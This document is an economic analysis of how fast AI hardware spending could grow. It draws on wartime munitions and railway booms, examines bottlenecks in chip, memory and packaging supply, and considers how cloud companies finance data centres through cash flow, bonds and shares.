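| Country | Output in 1940 ($ billion) | Output in 1944 ($ billion) | Multiple | Continuous growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
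| United States | 1.5 | 42 | 28 | 83% |
| Japan | 1 | 6 | 6 | 45% |
| Soviet Union | 5 | 16 | 3.2 | 29% |
| Britain | 3.5 | 11 | 3.1 | 29% |
| Germany | 6 | 17 | 2.8 | 26% |

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses the same rates. The low American starting point made the growth rate much higher. In 1940 Germany, with a much smaller economy, produced four times as many weapons as the United States. If American output had started at Germany's $6 billion and still reached $42 billion, its growth rate would have been 49%.

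American munitions output tripled in 1941, rose 4.4-fold in 1942, almost doubled in 1943 and then grew by only about a tenth in 1944. The average of 83% combines two years of extremely fast growth with a sharp slowdown as output neared its ceiling. By 1944 munitions took nearly a fifth of national output, which left little room for further growth. Tunguz (2025), a venture investor, puts all American war spending at about 38% of national output in its peak year.

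Much of the early growth came from factories that already existed. In February 1942 American carmakers stopped building cars for civilians and turned their plants, machine tools and workers over to tanks, engines and aircraft parts. New factories took longer. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941, but the plant could not produce about one bomber an hour until 1944. The country also had spare labour, since about one in seven workers was unemployed in 1940.

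Munitions makers did not have to guess how long demand would last or what customers would pay. The government ordered the weapons, financed many of the plants and rationed steel and rubber so that civilian producers could not compete for them. When the war ended, it cancelled the contracts and the manufacturers went back to making cars. A company considering a chip factory has none of this protection unless a government provides it.

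The wartime rates are therefore a reasonable guide to what a government can achieve when it takes control of an industry that resembles many others, but they are probably too high for chips, even with an equally determined government.

### Conflicting figures for American railways

Estimates of the peak share for American railways range from under 3% to 6%. A footnote in the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 0.2% of output in 1830, 0.9% in 1839 and a peak of 2.6% in 1854. The financial historian Liaquat Ahamed gives 2–3% for the 1870s in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (2026). The 6% figure comes from the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, as reported by Advisor Perspectives (2025), and Tunguz also uses it.

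The lower figures are fairly consistent with each other, and the White House footnote cites academic research for its series. The 6% figure may be based on a broader measure, such as the value of all the shares and bonds that railway companies issued, much of which was never spent on track. The safer figure is 2–3% until someone reconciles the estimates.

None of the estimates from earlier booms can be very precise. *Long Cycles* (Ulmer, 1954), the standard study of American railway investment after 1870, warns that its yearly figures before about 1910 are less reliable. A later index built from physical counts of track and rolling stock moved differently from Ulmer's dollar figures.

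Ulmer's longer-term findings are more reliable. American railway investment rose and fell in waves of 10 to 23 years, and each peak roughly coincided with or followed an unusually severe business downturn. One such downturn began in 1873, when the investment bank Jay Cooke failed after backing the Northern Pacific Railroad. But milder recessions often did not reduce railway investment. It fell in only two of the five recessions that occurred during its two long upswings after 1920. By analogy, an ordinary recession might slow spending on computing hardware without ending the boom.

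### How recent comparisons with AI are made

Analysts have used at least four different measures to compare AI with the railways, which is why some find that AI is much smaller and others find that it is already larger.

In July 2025 Kedrosky put spending on AI data centres, as a share of output, at about 20% of the railway peak (quoted in Willison, 2025). Advisor Perspectives later reported his AI estimate as 1.2% of American output, which implies a railway peak of about 6%. Using the White House's railway peak of 2.6% instead would raise the ratio from 20% to 46%, so the comparison depends heavily on the choice of railway estimate.

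The White House calculates that AI-related investment raised output at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, and likens this contribution to growth to the scale of railway investment. But the railway figures in its footnote are shares of output, and the footnote acknowledges that its economists couldn't find railways' contribution to growth. The two measures differ a great deal, since an industry that spends 2% of output every year contributes close to zero to growth. British railway investment did contribute a lot to growth in 1846, when it rose by £16.9 million, equal to 3.1% of the previous year's output.

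Vanguard, an investment company, charts the change in each boom's share of output since the boom began. This works well for a sudden rise because it leaves out spending that would have happened anyway. The chart's vertical axis stops at 1.2 percentage points, so it could not show British railways, which gained 6.3 points in three years. AI looks unusually steep partly because of which booms Vanguard compares it with.

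The BIS divides investment in each boom by its level at the low point beforehand. This multiple measures growth, so a boom that begins from almost nothing can have a huge multiple while remaining small. After the BIS report came out, Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026) nevertheless said that the scale of the AI boom had "dwarfed" the spread of railways and the internet. The BIS chart also seems to track something wider than railways, because it goes up to only four times the starting level, while British railway investment rose ninefold between 1843 and 1847. Total British investment rose 3.3-fold, which would fit the chart.

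To forecast hardware spending, an analyst needs two measures from the same series. Spending as a share of output best shows how much further a boom could go, and the growth rate best shows how fast it could grow.

### What carries over to chips

Railways last much longer than chips. Kedrosky makes this point in a passage quoted by Willison, describing data centres as short-lived facilities that need frequent new hardware. Suppose a country spends heavily for a few years and then stops completely. If 2% of a railway wears out each year, 82% of it is left ten years later. If chips wear out at 30% a year, the rate GATE assumes for computing hardware, only 3% of them are left, though the buildings and power connections would last longer.

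A short burst of railway spending could therefore support growth for decades. A study cited by the American technology think tank ITIF (2020) found that American output in 1890 would have been 24.8% lower without railways. In the 1960s the economist Robert Fogel had put the loss at under 5%, so the size of the benefit is unsettled, but on either estimate it came mostly from track laid years earlier. Chip owners would have to keep buying chips to get a similarly lasting benefit. This makes continued high spending more necessary if AI succeeds, and a collapse in spending more damaging to computing capacity if investors lose faith.

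How long equipment lasts affects what a bust leaves behind. In 2002 only 2.7% of America's fibre-optic lines were in use, but the cables were still there when traffic grew enough to need them. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models AI companies as competitors for a few dominant positions and finds that they invest about 50% more than would be efficient. Because AI hardware is specialised, a company that fails has to sell it at a heavy loss. Other AI developers could then buy compute cheaply, but they would have only a few years to use it.

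Converting existing plants raises AI chip output less than it raised munitions output. Once chipmakers have switched their advanced plants from phone processors to AI processors, further growth has to come from new plants. Willow Run is a better guide to that growth than the first year of wartime conversion.

The supply chain is a larger obstacle. British railway companies did almost all their construction by hand, and in 1847 they employed about twice as many labourers as the British Army had soldiers. They could build faster by hiring more labourers, but chipmakers can't expand that way. The 72% growth in British railway investment shows how fast investors can supply money, but it is a poor guide to how fast chipmakers could turn that money into chips.

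Measuring a boom as a share of one country's output also overstates how much of the world's output it used. If Britain produced about 7% of world output in 1847, its railways used roughly 0.5% of world output that year. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each used something like 0.1%. The only precedent for spending a tenth or more of world output on a single purpose is the Second World War, when several of the largest economies each devoted more than a third of their output to the war.

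A single country can also expand faster than the world as a whole, because it can import what it lacks. American railway builders bought iron rails from Britain and sold bonds to European investors. The United States is doing something similar now. Advisor Perspectives notes that US net imports of information technology had risen by almost half a percent of output in two years. If every large economy tried to buy more chips at the same time, they would bid against each other for the output of the same few factories.

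### Famous booms and convenient dates

People remember the British railway boom of the 1840s because it was enormous and ended badly. The boom of the 1830s paid off, but Odlyzko found that economists who mentioned it at all had mostly described only its early crash. He also counts a third great boom in the 1860s, which is much less well known. A list of famous booms will therefore overrepresent both very large booms and those that ended in disaster.

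The BIS list of past booms consists of canals, British railways, the late 1920s and the dotcom years. The BIS observes that all of them attracted more capital than their returns could justify and ended in recessions. This is to be expected, since these episodes are famous for their crashes. The list is good evidence that such booms can end in recessions, but it can't be used to estimate how likely the next one is to do so.

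Accounts of state projects have the opposite bias, because governments and historians like to recall the ones that worked. In 1980 the US Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to replace imported oil with fuel made from coal and shale, and planned to spend up to $88 billion. Oil prices fell, and Congress closed the corporation a few years later, after it had spent a small part of the money. Comparisons with AI rarely include cases like this, in which leaders recognised a strategic need and began to act on it, but no great mobilisation followed.

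The choice of dates can distort a growth rate as much as the choice of boom. In a single data series, British railway investment grew at 72% a year from 1844 to 1847, 17% a year from the previous boom's peak in 1839 to the peak in 1847, and 3% a year from 1840 to 1850. The 72% figure covers three years that could only have been picked out in hindsight.

Davidson's 22% is a growth rate for the number of chips over many years after recognition. The fastest rates in the table lasted two to four years and, except for the munitions rates, measure growth in spending. They make it look quite possible for hardware spending that starts at around 1% of output to grow by 50% or more a year for a few years. They give much less support to a forecast that such growth will last a decade, because every boom here with a comparable series peaked within five years, except American railways, which grew far more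 slowly.

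## How fast chip and data-centre production can expand

Making and running more AI chips requires more lithography machines, factories, memory, servers, buildings and electricity, and the scarcest of these limits how fast computing capacity can expand.

Suppose suppliers can make processors for 120 AI chips, memory for 100 and packaging for 110. Memory then limits output to 100 chips. Expanding packaging capacity by 20% would not change that, but expanding memory capacity by 20% would raise output to 110, the most that packaging allows.

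### From lithography machines to data centres

| Stage | Time needed | Recent or planned growth | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | A year or more to raise output | Capacity of about 65 machines in 2026, with 30% more planned for 2027 | Planned supply is below demand for 2027 and 2028 |
| Advanced chip factories | Two to five years for a new one; existing ones make wafers about 16 weeks before shipment | TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity due to more than double in 2027 | Short supply |
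| Advanced packaging | About 8 weeks before shipment in existing plants | Capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025 | Short supply |
| High-bandwidth memory | Needed at least 8 weeks before shipment | Market value rose from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025 | Probably the tightest stage |
| AI servers | Dell's backlog equals about 17 months of sales | Shipments up 32% in 2026, with almost 36% forecast for 2027 | Short of parts, especially memory |
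| Data-centre buildings | One to two years; 122 days in an exceptional case | No comparable figure | American cloud companies well prepared, according to TSMC |
| Electricity | Often several years for a new grid connection | Very roughly 15% a year | A problem at some sites, but probably not the main limit |

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In July 2026 it said it could make about 65 of the standard type that year, planned to add 30% to that capacity for 2027, and was studying another 30% for 2028 (ASML, 2026). By October it expected to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and was looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028 (Nordqvist, 2026).

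The 30% refers to machines made per year. Chipmakers keep them for a long time, so the number in use grows more slowly. If chipmakers had 300 machines at the end of 2025 (a round figure for illustration) and retired none, ASML's plans would raise the total by 22% in 2026, 23% in 2027 and 24% in 2028, just under the 25% a year that Davidson's central estimate implies for chips. Chipmakers can also get more out of their existing machines, and ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrades rose from €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to €3.3 billion in the third. But newer chips tend to need more passes through an EUV machine, which offsets part of the gain.

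TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, it said it had nearly 20 plants under construction (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). The building for its second Arizona plant was complete, but TSMC didn't expect volume production there until the third quarter of 2027 because it still had to install the equipment. It also announced another plant in Tainan, Taiwan, for its 3-nanometre process, one generation behind its newest. Production there is due in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the announcement. That is faster than the two to five years in Davidson's sources, although TSMC may have begun preparing earlier, and it already has experienced staff and suppliers in Tainan.

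Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Industry estimates used by Epoch AI put CoWoS capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main limit on AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, but the constraint eased as TSMC expanded. But in July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

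High-bandwidth memory became the main limit on AI chip production in 2025. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of that year. By May 2026 the three companies that make it had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Newer chips also use more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the older H200, so memory output would have to roughly double to make the same number of chips, though each chip would be more powerful.

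TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* also concludes that the limit had moved from packaging to memory by mid-2026. But *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that in September TSMC was short of 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and packaging capacity at the same time. This suggests that memory was not the only limit on AI chips, since TSMC should otherwise have had spare packaging capacity. Some of the shortage may be exaggerated, because customers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to order more than they need.

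AI server shipments are growing more slowly than packaging capacity did. TrendForce estimates growth of 32% in 2026 and almost 36% in 2027, according to EconoTimes. Dell's $95 billion backlog is nearly six times its latest quarterly revenue from AI servers, or about 17 months of sales at that rate. Assembling a server takes far less time than that, so most of the delay must come from waiting for parts or from customers who asked for later delivery.

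Analysts disagree about whether electricity is a tighter limit than chips. A Stanford course page gives rough growth rates of 45% a year for chip production and 15% for energy capacity, and concludes that energy is the bottleneck. RCR Wireless' *The compute industrial complex* argues that chips are the bottleneck. Growth rates alone can't settle the question, because AI uses a small share of all electricity and can take a larger one. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) expected AI to use 50 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2027, or around 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. Getting enough power to a particular site is a harder problem than finding enough nationally.

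A lack of power was probably not the main limit in late 2026, because buyers were still competing for memory and wafers. If it had been, chips would have piled up in warehouses and that competition would have stopped. TSMC, which would suffer from such a pile-up, sent its own staff to check construction and power supply at American data centres and told investors that the feedback was good.

### Taking capacity from phones and computers

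AI chip production can grow faster than the chip industry for a while by taking over capacity in the most advanced factories, which also make processors for phones, personal computers and network equipment. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four large AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs that become processors. They could therefore still outbid phone makers for wafers, but other buyers had little HBM or packaging left for them to take.

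AI chip designers can afford to bid high partly because wafers are a small part of their costs. Processors accounted for only 13–14% of what the four designers spent on chip components in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's cost estimates. A 50% rise in processor prices would raise their component costs by about 7%.

Diversion can't continue forever. Suppose AI uses 20% of advanced capacity, total capacity grows 15% a year, and AI's use grows 60% a year. AI's share is then multiplied by 1.60 ÷ 1.15 = 1.39 each year, and reaches 80% after:

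ln(80 ÷ 20) ÷ ln 1.39 ≈ 4.2 years

| Year | Total capacity | Used by AI | Left for everything else | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 1 | 115 | 32 | 83 | 28% |
| 2 | 132 | 51 | 81 | 39% |
| 3 | 152 | 82 | 70 | 54% |
| 4 | 175 | 131 | 44 | 75% |

Other buyers' capacity rises slightly in the first two years, because AI mostly uses newly added capacity. It falls by almost half in the next two. If AI can't take more than 80% of total capacity, its growth has to fall from 60% to 15% a year when it reaches that share, unless the whole industry starts growing faster. The real slowdown would probably begin earlier and be more gradual, since the last phone and computer makers to give up capacity would be the ones willing to pay most for it.

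The date when AI reaches 80% of capacity depends heavily on the assumptions. If AI started with 12% of capacity, it would take about a year and a half longer. If total capacity grew 30% a year instead of 15%, it would take 6.7 years. As AI's share rises, total capacity also has to grow much faster to meet AI's demand without taking anything from other buyers. For AI's use to grow 60% in a year, total capacity has to grow 12% when AI's share is 20%, but 48% when it is 80%.

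Dean's forecast, written for the AI 2027 scenario, includes a similar slowdown. He assumed that wafer capacity would grow about 15% a year and that packaging and memory would limit growth in AI chip production to 65% a year. He expected a wafer shortage to reduce that growth to about 25% a year after 2027. Performance per chip would also improve by about 35% a year, so growth in the computing power produced each year would slow from about 2.2-fold to 1.7-fold.

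Wafers became scarce sooner than Dean expected. In April 2025 he thought they were very unlikely to limit AI chip production in the next three years, but a year later TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) described fierce competition for 3-nanometre capacity. His calculation combined the 3- and 5-nanometre lines, but AI chip designers were moving to 3 nanometres, where supply was smaller and they had to compete with phone makers for it.

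TSMC is responding partly by converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production. In the third quarter of 2026, 68% of its revenue came from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips but also processors for personal computers and ordinary servers. Another 21% came from phones. Phone revenue still grew 10% from the previous quarter, although this may be partly seasonal because new phones usually come out in the autumn. This looks more like the first two years of the example than the last two.

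AI already takes nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so to make more, manufacturers have to build new lines or convert ones that make ordinary memory. Conversion reduces the supply of ordinary memory, which helps explain why makers of phones and personal computers paid so much more for memory in 2026.

The 15% growth rate for total capacity may now be too low for the most advanced factories, given ASML's plans. It is less clearly too low for the industry as a whole. TechInsights puts growth in the chip market at only 11% in constant dollars, with most of the remaining nominal growth coming from higher prices.

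### Why suppliers hesitate to build

The risk that a boom will end before a new factory has paid for itself is greatest for companies far from the final buyer. Suppose a chipmaker has 100 lithography machines and replaces 5 a year. It would buy 25 machines in a year when it expands capacity by 20%, but only 10 in a year when it expands by 5%. Slower growth in chip production can therefore cut the machine maker's orders by 60%, even though production is still rising.

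ASML faces this risk now. Some customers have expressed interest in machines for 2029 and 2030, and ASML has to hire staff and commission parts well before then. But as Nordqvist points out, interest is not an order, and customers can change their forecasts before delivery.

Shortages can also be profitable for the companies that could end them. Suppose a memory maker sells 100 units at a profit of $60 each, and adding 20 units would lower the price of every unit by $10. Its profit would be $6,000 either way, before the cost of the new factory. Only three companies make HBM, so each has to consider how its own expansion would affect the price. This gives them a reason to build less than their customers want, even if they expect the boom to last.

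Competition, however, gives TSMC a reason to expand. Wei told investors that the company didn't want to leave business to others, and it was in talks about using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory project backed by Elon Musk. TSMC nevertheless kept its 2026 capital expenditure budget at $60–64 billion while raising its revenue growth forecast from slightly over 40% to about 44%. This may have been caution, but TSMC also said that equipment was in short supply, so it might not have been able to buy much more that year with a bigger budget. Analysts expected it to spend $75–90 billion in 2027.

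Customers can persuade suppliers to build sooner by taking on some of the risk. Suppose a new memory line costs $20 billion and, ignoring interest, earns $30 billion over its life if the boom continues or $10 billion if there is a slump. The manufacturer expects a profit only if it thinks the chance of a slump is below 50%. If a customer pays $6 billion in advance for memory and loses the money if it backs out, the line brings in $16 billion in a slump. The manufacturer then expects a profit as long as it thinks the chance of a slump is below 71%.

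A long contract can also protect the manufacturer, without an advance payment. If customers guaranteed at least $20 billion of purchases, the manufacturer could build without fear of a loss, as long as those customers could still pay. But a slump that made a customer want to cancel might also bankrupt that customer, so an advance payment protects the manufacturer better.

ASML (2026) reported in April that chipmakers were speeding up their expansion plans, supported by long-term agreements with their customers. Epoch AI cites reports that large customers had also offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix and even for its EUV machines. Such offers make SK hynix more willing to expand, but they can't supply more EUV machines than ASML has the capacity to make. If other chipmakers want the same machines, the offers mainly change who gets them first.

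### AI and robots in construction and chipmaking

AI itself might speed up the expansion. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, describes how this could happen in three stages. AI would first direct human workers, then control robots that build more robots and factories, and eventually run very small machines that can copy themselves in days or weeks. Forethought is not very confident in the note's methods or conclusions.

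In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them as they worked. Forethought estimates that this could double each worker's output, that better-run companies could triple output, and that people moving from office jobs to manual work could double it again. Together these gains would multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

Chip factories would probably gain much less. The threefold gain comes from bringing the average company up to the level of the best, but TSMC already makes most advanced chips and is presumably one of the best-run manufacturers in the world. Its factories also depend more on scarce machines than on manual labour. The first stage could help more with constructing buildings and with training workers at equipment suppliers. Dean forecast that by 2027 the use of AI in chip design would raise the efficiency of the average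 new chip by only about 9% over the existing trend.

The second stage could have a larger effect, because once robots can build robots, the number of human workers no longer limits production. Forethought bases its estimate of how fast the robots could multiply on American manufacturing, where the value added in a year is about half the value of the physical capital. This suggests a doubling time of two years, which round-the-clock operation and better management by AI might shorten to about one.

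Another of Forethought's estimates starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. But a robot's price today covers the use of existing factories, and doubling the number of robots would eventually require new factories. Allowing for these lengthens the doubling time from five months to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour might shorten it to about one year. Forethought's main text gives a doubling time of around a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

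Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses input-output tables for American industry, so his estimate includes the mines, power plants and machine makers that factories depend on. He finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, without any new technology. Growth would be slower at first, because today's economy makes too few of the necessary machines. Even if AI that could do all human work arrived immediately, total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

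A weakness of this method for forecasting chip production is that it groups companies into industries. Binder's model of the transition has 71 industries, so a shortage of EUV machines is averaged out across a much larger group. That may not matter much for the economy as a whole, since he finds that robots and chips make up a small part of total output. But it matters a great deal for hardware spending, because a shortage of one machine can hold back AI chip production while steel and electricity production grow quickly.

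Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could do the last one. This works only if those workers can learn the remaining task in time, which would be hard for former office workers if the task were, for example, aligning the mirrors in a lithography machine.

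Governments might also restrict automation. Binder thinks they could slow it but not stop it, because factories would move to countries that allowed them and those countries would become much richer. This argument is less convincing for advanced chips, because production depends on a few companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. American export controls have already closed most of the Chinese market to foreign HBM makers, so governments can interrupt this supply chain.

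*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to very fast growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concludes that most are unlikely to be decisive. It argues that such growth is plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how severe the physical bottlenecks would be.

AI may not do much to speed up chip and data-centre production in the first years after transformative AI is widely recognised. In Davidson's model, this recognition comes when AI can do only 6% of cognitive tasks, and AI may be able to do cognitive work well before robots can do construction. Suppose a new chip factory takes 30 months, with 6 for planning, 12 for construction and 12 for installing and testing equipment. AI that halves the planning time saves 3 months. Robots that halve the construction time save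 another 6, but the factory still can't open until its lithography machines arrive.

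## Who can pay for the expansion

Companies pay for chips and data centres long before earning revenue from them. Large cloud companies first spend cash from their own businesses, which they can do without persuading lenders or new investors. When that cash runs short, they borrow, sell new shares or ask customers to pay early. Governments are usually the last to provide funding, though a military rivalry could lead them to do so sooner.

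### From cash flow to borrowing

Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. In December 2025, Fortune reported a Bank of America forecast that left the five largest cloud companies with plenty of free cash flow. Their operating cash flow would almost double to $1.1 trillion by 2029, while their capital expenditure would reach only $632 billion. Analysts now expect that spending to reach about $800 billion in 2026, passing the 2029 forecast three years early, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026).

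The results for the third quarter of 2026 show the effect:

| Company | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) | Shortfall as a share of capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 77.3 | −33.5 | 43% |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 18% |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | 6% |
| Microsoft | 45.2, including finance leases | +18.6 | None |

*The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) gives Amazon's capital expenditure, and the other figures come from 张. Together the four companies spent about $26 billion more than they brought in. This shortfall is only an eighth of their capital expenditure, which *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts at over $210 billion, up 84% in a year. A $5.2 billion European Union fine also accounts for more than half of Alphabet's shortfall. But cash flow is falling quickly. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion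 in the year to September 2025 to −$42.4 billion in the year to September 2026.

The companies have borrowed more than these shortfalls required, partly because they also pay dividends and set money aside for later construction. FactSet (2026) calculates that debt at the five largest, including Oracle, grew by the equivalent of 9% of their capital expenditure in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the 12 months to mid-2026.

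Matt Brill, a bond manager at Invesco, expects the companies' free cash flow to reach a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) notes that Invesco's funds may hold the companies' debt. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the rating agency S&P also expects a recovery in 2029. Both forecasts assume that growth in capital expenditure will slow, whereas a forecast of faster spending after recognition assumes the opposite.

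Suppose the companies start with $800 billion of operating cash flow and $800 billion of capital expenditure, and cash flow grows 30% a year, the rate Brill gives for their earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. If capital expenditure grows 25% a year, the yearly equivalent of Davidson's 22% continuous rate, they never need to borrow. If it grows 50% a year, they are short by $160 billion in the first year, $448 billion in the second and $942 billion in the third. So Davidson's central rate is fairly easy to finance if earnings keep growing this fast, but a boom like the one in 2026 depends on outside money within a year or two.

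### Bonds and private credit

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had issued about $229 billion of bonds in 2026 by late November, based on Brill's figures. The five largest cloud companies issued $121 billion in 2025 and $40 billion in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). Goldman Sachs expects $400 billion in 2027, as Murugaboopathy (2026) reports.

Some of this debt will come due decades after the chips are worthless. *AI's debt bill* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta has sold bonds that mature in 2065 and Alphabet has sold a 100-year note. Investors who buy these are relying on the companies' advertising and cloud businesses for repayment. Relying on them is reasonable so far. The companies' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have risen by $323 billion. Four of the five companies owe about one year of such earnings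 or less.

Oracle is the exception. In July 2026 S&P lowered its rating to BBB−, one step above speculative grade. Many pension funds and insurers have to limit their holdings of speculative-grade debt, so a company rated BBB− can suddenly lose access to a large group of lenders if it is downgraded again.

Investors may not want too much debt from one industry, even from strong borrowers. The Federal Reserve found that AI and other advanced computing accounted for about 31% of new investment-grade debt from non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). The asset manager Vontobel estimated that $1.5 trillion of AI-related bonds over five years would make up 15–20% of most corporate bond indexes (Quartz, 2026). Fund managers who already hold that much would probably want higher interest to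 buy more.

Lenders have asked for only slightly more interest so far. Four of the companies paid a median of 0.30 percentage points above risk-free rates on two- to four-year bonds in 2025, and 0.40 points by July 2026. On $400 billion of new debt, that increase would add $400 million a year in interest, too little to change anyone's plans.

Private credit consists of loans that investment funds and insurers make directly to borrowers. In a typical data-centre deal, a developer sets up a separate company, which borrows to build the centre, and a cloud company signs a long lease. The lenders rely on the rent for repayment. The cloud company may also promise to make up the difference if the building is worth less than an agreed amount when the lease ends. Meta has given one such guarantee for $28 billion, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026).

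The Federal Reserve counts more than $3 trillion of obligations that don't appear as debt at seven technology companies. Over $1 trillion is in leases that have not begun, and over $2 trillion is in purchase contracts and guarantees. Cape Fear Advisors (*How to Read an AI Headline*, 2026) rebuilt the total from company filings and found that guarantees for other companies make up only about 4% of it. Most of the rest is the companies' own leases and orders. The $3 trillion is mainly a claim on their future cash flow, so adding it to the money they have raised would be a mistake.

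Private credit is also limited. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, estimated that the whole market, across all industries, was worth $1.5–2.0 trillion at the end of 2024. Private credit could not finance even half of $1 trillion a year for long without growing very quickly.

### Shareholders and customers

Selling new shares is a better way to finance a risky investment than borrowing, because the company never has to repay the money. In June 2026 Alphabet arranged to sell $84.75 billion of new shares, the largest share sale ever by a listed company. About $40 billion of that was mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards, leaving $44.75 billion for AI and other general purposes. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn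 profit*).

But selling shares becomes a more expensive way to raise money just when investors lose confidence. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 13% the day after its third-quarter results, cutting its market value by more than $500 billion (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow*, 2026). At the lower price, Alphabet would have to issue about 15% more shares to raise the same sum. AI developers depend on shareholders even more than the cloud companies do, and investors expect both OpenAI and Anthropic to go public, which would put them in competition with the cloud companies for stock market investors' money.

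Customers can help by paying in advance, but their contracts matter more, because lenders are more willing to finance a data centre if a customer has already agreed to use it. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have $1.7 trillion of unfulfilled cloud orders.

However, the customer's money may originally have come from the supplier. Suppose a chip designer buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, which spends the money on cloud computing, and the cloud company spends it on the designer's chips. The three transactions total $30 billion, but they all use the designer's original $10 billion. The designer has in effect exchanged chips for shares in the developer. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports a Bank of England warning that such arrangements can hide who bears the risk.

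### The revenue needed to justify $1 trillion

Investors will keep supplying money only if they expect enough revenue to repay them. For an asset that lasts n years and has to earn a yearly return r, the owner needs to collect this much each year, after operating costs:

price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* (2026) divides AI investment in 2026 into about 65% for computing equipment and 35% for buildings and power. Suppose the equipment lasts 5 years, the buildings and power supply last 20, investors require 10% a year, and electricity, staff and repairs cost $50 billion a year. Ignoring tax, an investment of $1 trillion then needs:

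- computing equipment: $650 billion × 0.2638 = $171.5 billion a year
- buildings and power: $350 billion × 0.1175 = $41.1 billion a year
- operating costs: $50 billion a year
- total: about $263 billion a year

The answer depends more on how long the chips last than on the return investors require:

| Life of computing equipment | Revenue needed at a 5% return ($ billion a year) | At 10% | At 15% |
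|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 317 | 352 | 391 |
| 4 years | 261 | 296 | 334 |
| 5 years | 228 | 263 | 300 |
| 6 years | 206 | 240 | 278 |

Shortening a chip's life from five years to four costs its owner almost as much as raising the required return from 10% to 15%. FactSet notes that the cloud companies assume their chips will last five or six years, while sceptics such as the investor Michael Burry argue for three or four. Rental and resale prices support the companies' assumption for now, since Nvidia chips released three to six years ago still earn good money. But this is partly because chips are scarce. If factories expand enough to end the shortage, owners may replace old chips sooner, so the expansion could reduce the profit on the hardware it adds.

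The $263 billion pays for only one year's investment. If companies invest $1 trillion every year, by the fifth year they have five sets of equipment to pay for and need about $1.3 trillion of yearly revenue.

In September 2026 Goldman Sachs's strategists estimated that five large cloud companies would need about $300 billion a year of AI revenue to break even, according to الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026). On the assumptions above, $300 billion a year would provide a 10% return on a single investment of about $1.1 trillion. That is slightly less than the $1.2 trillion Goldman expects the five to spend in 2027, so it would not pay for several such years in a row. Breaking even is also a lower standard than earning 10%. Goldman thinks users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for the cloud companies to earn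 strong returns and application providers to earn high margins, which is much closer to the $1.3 trillion.

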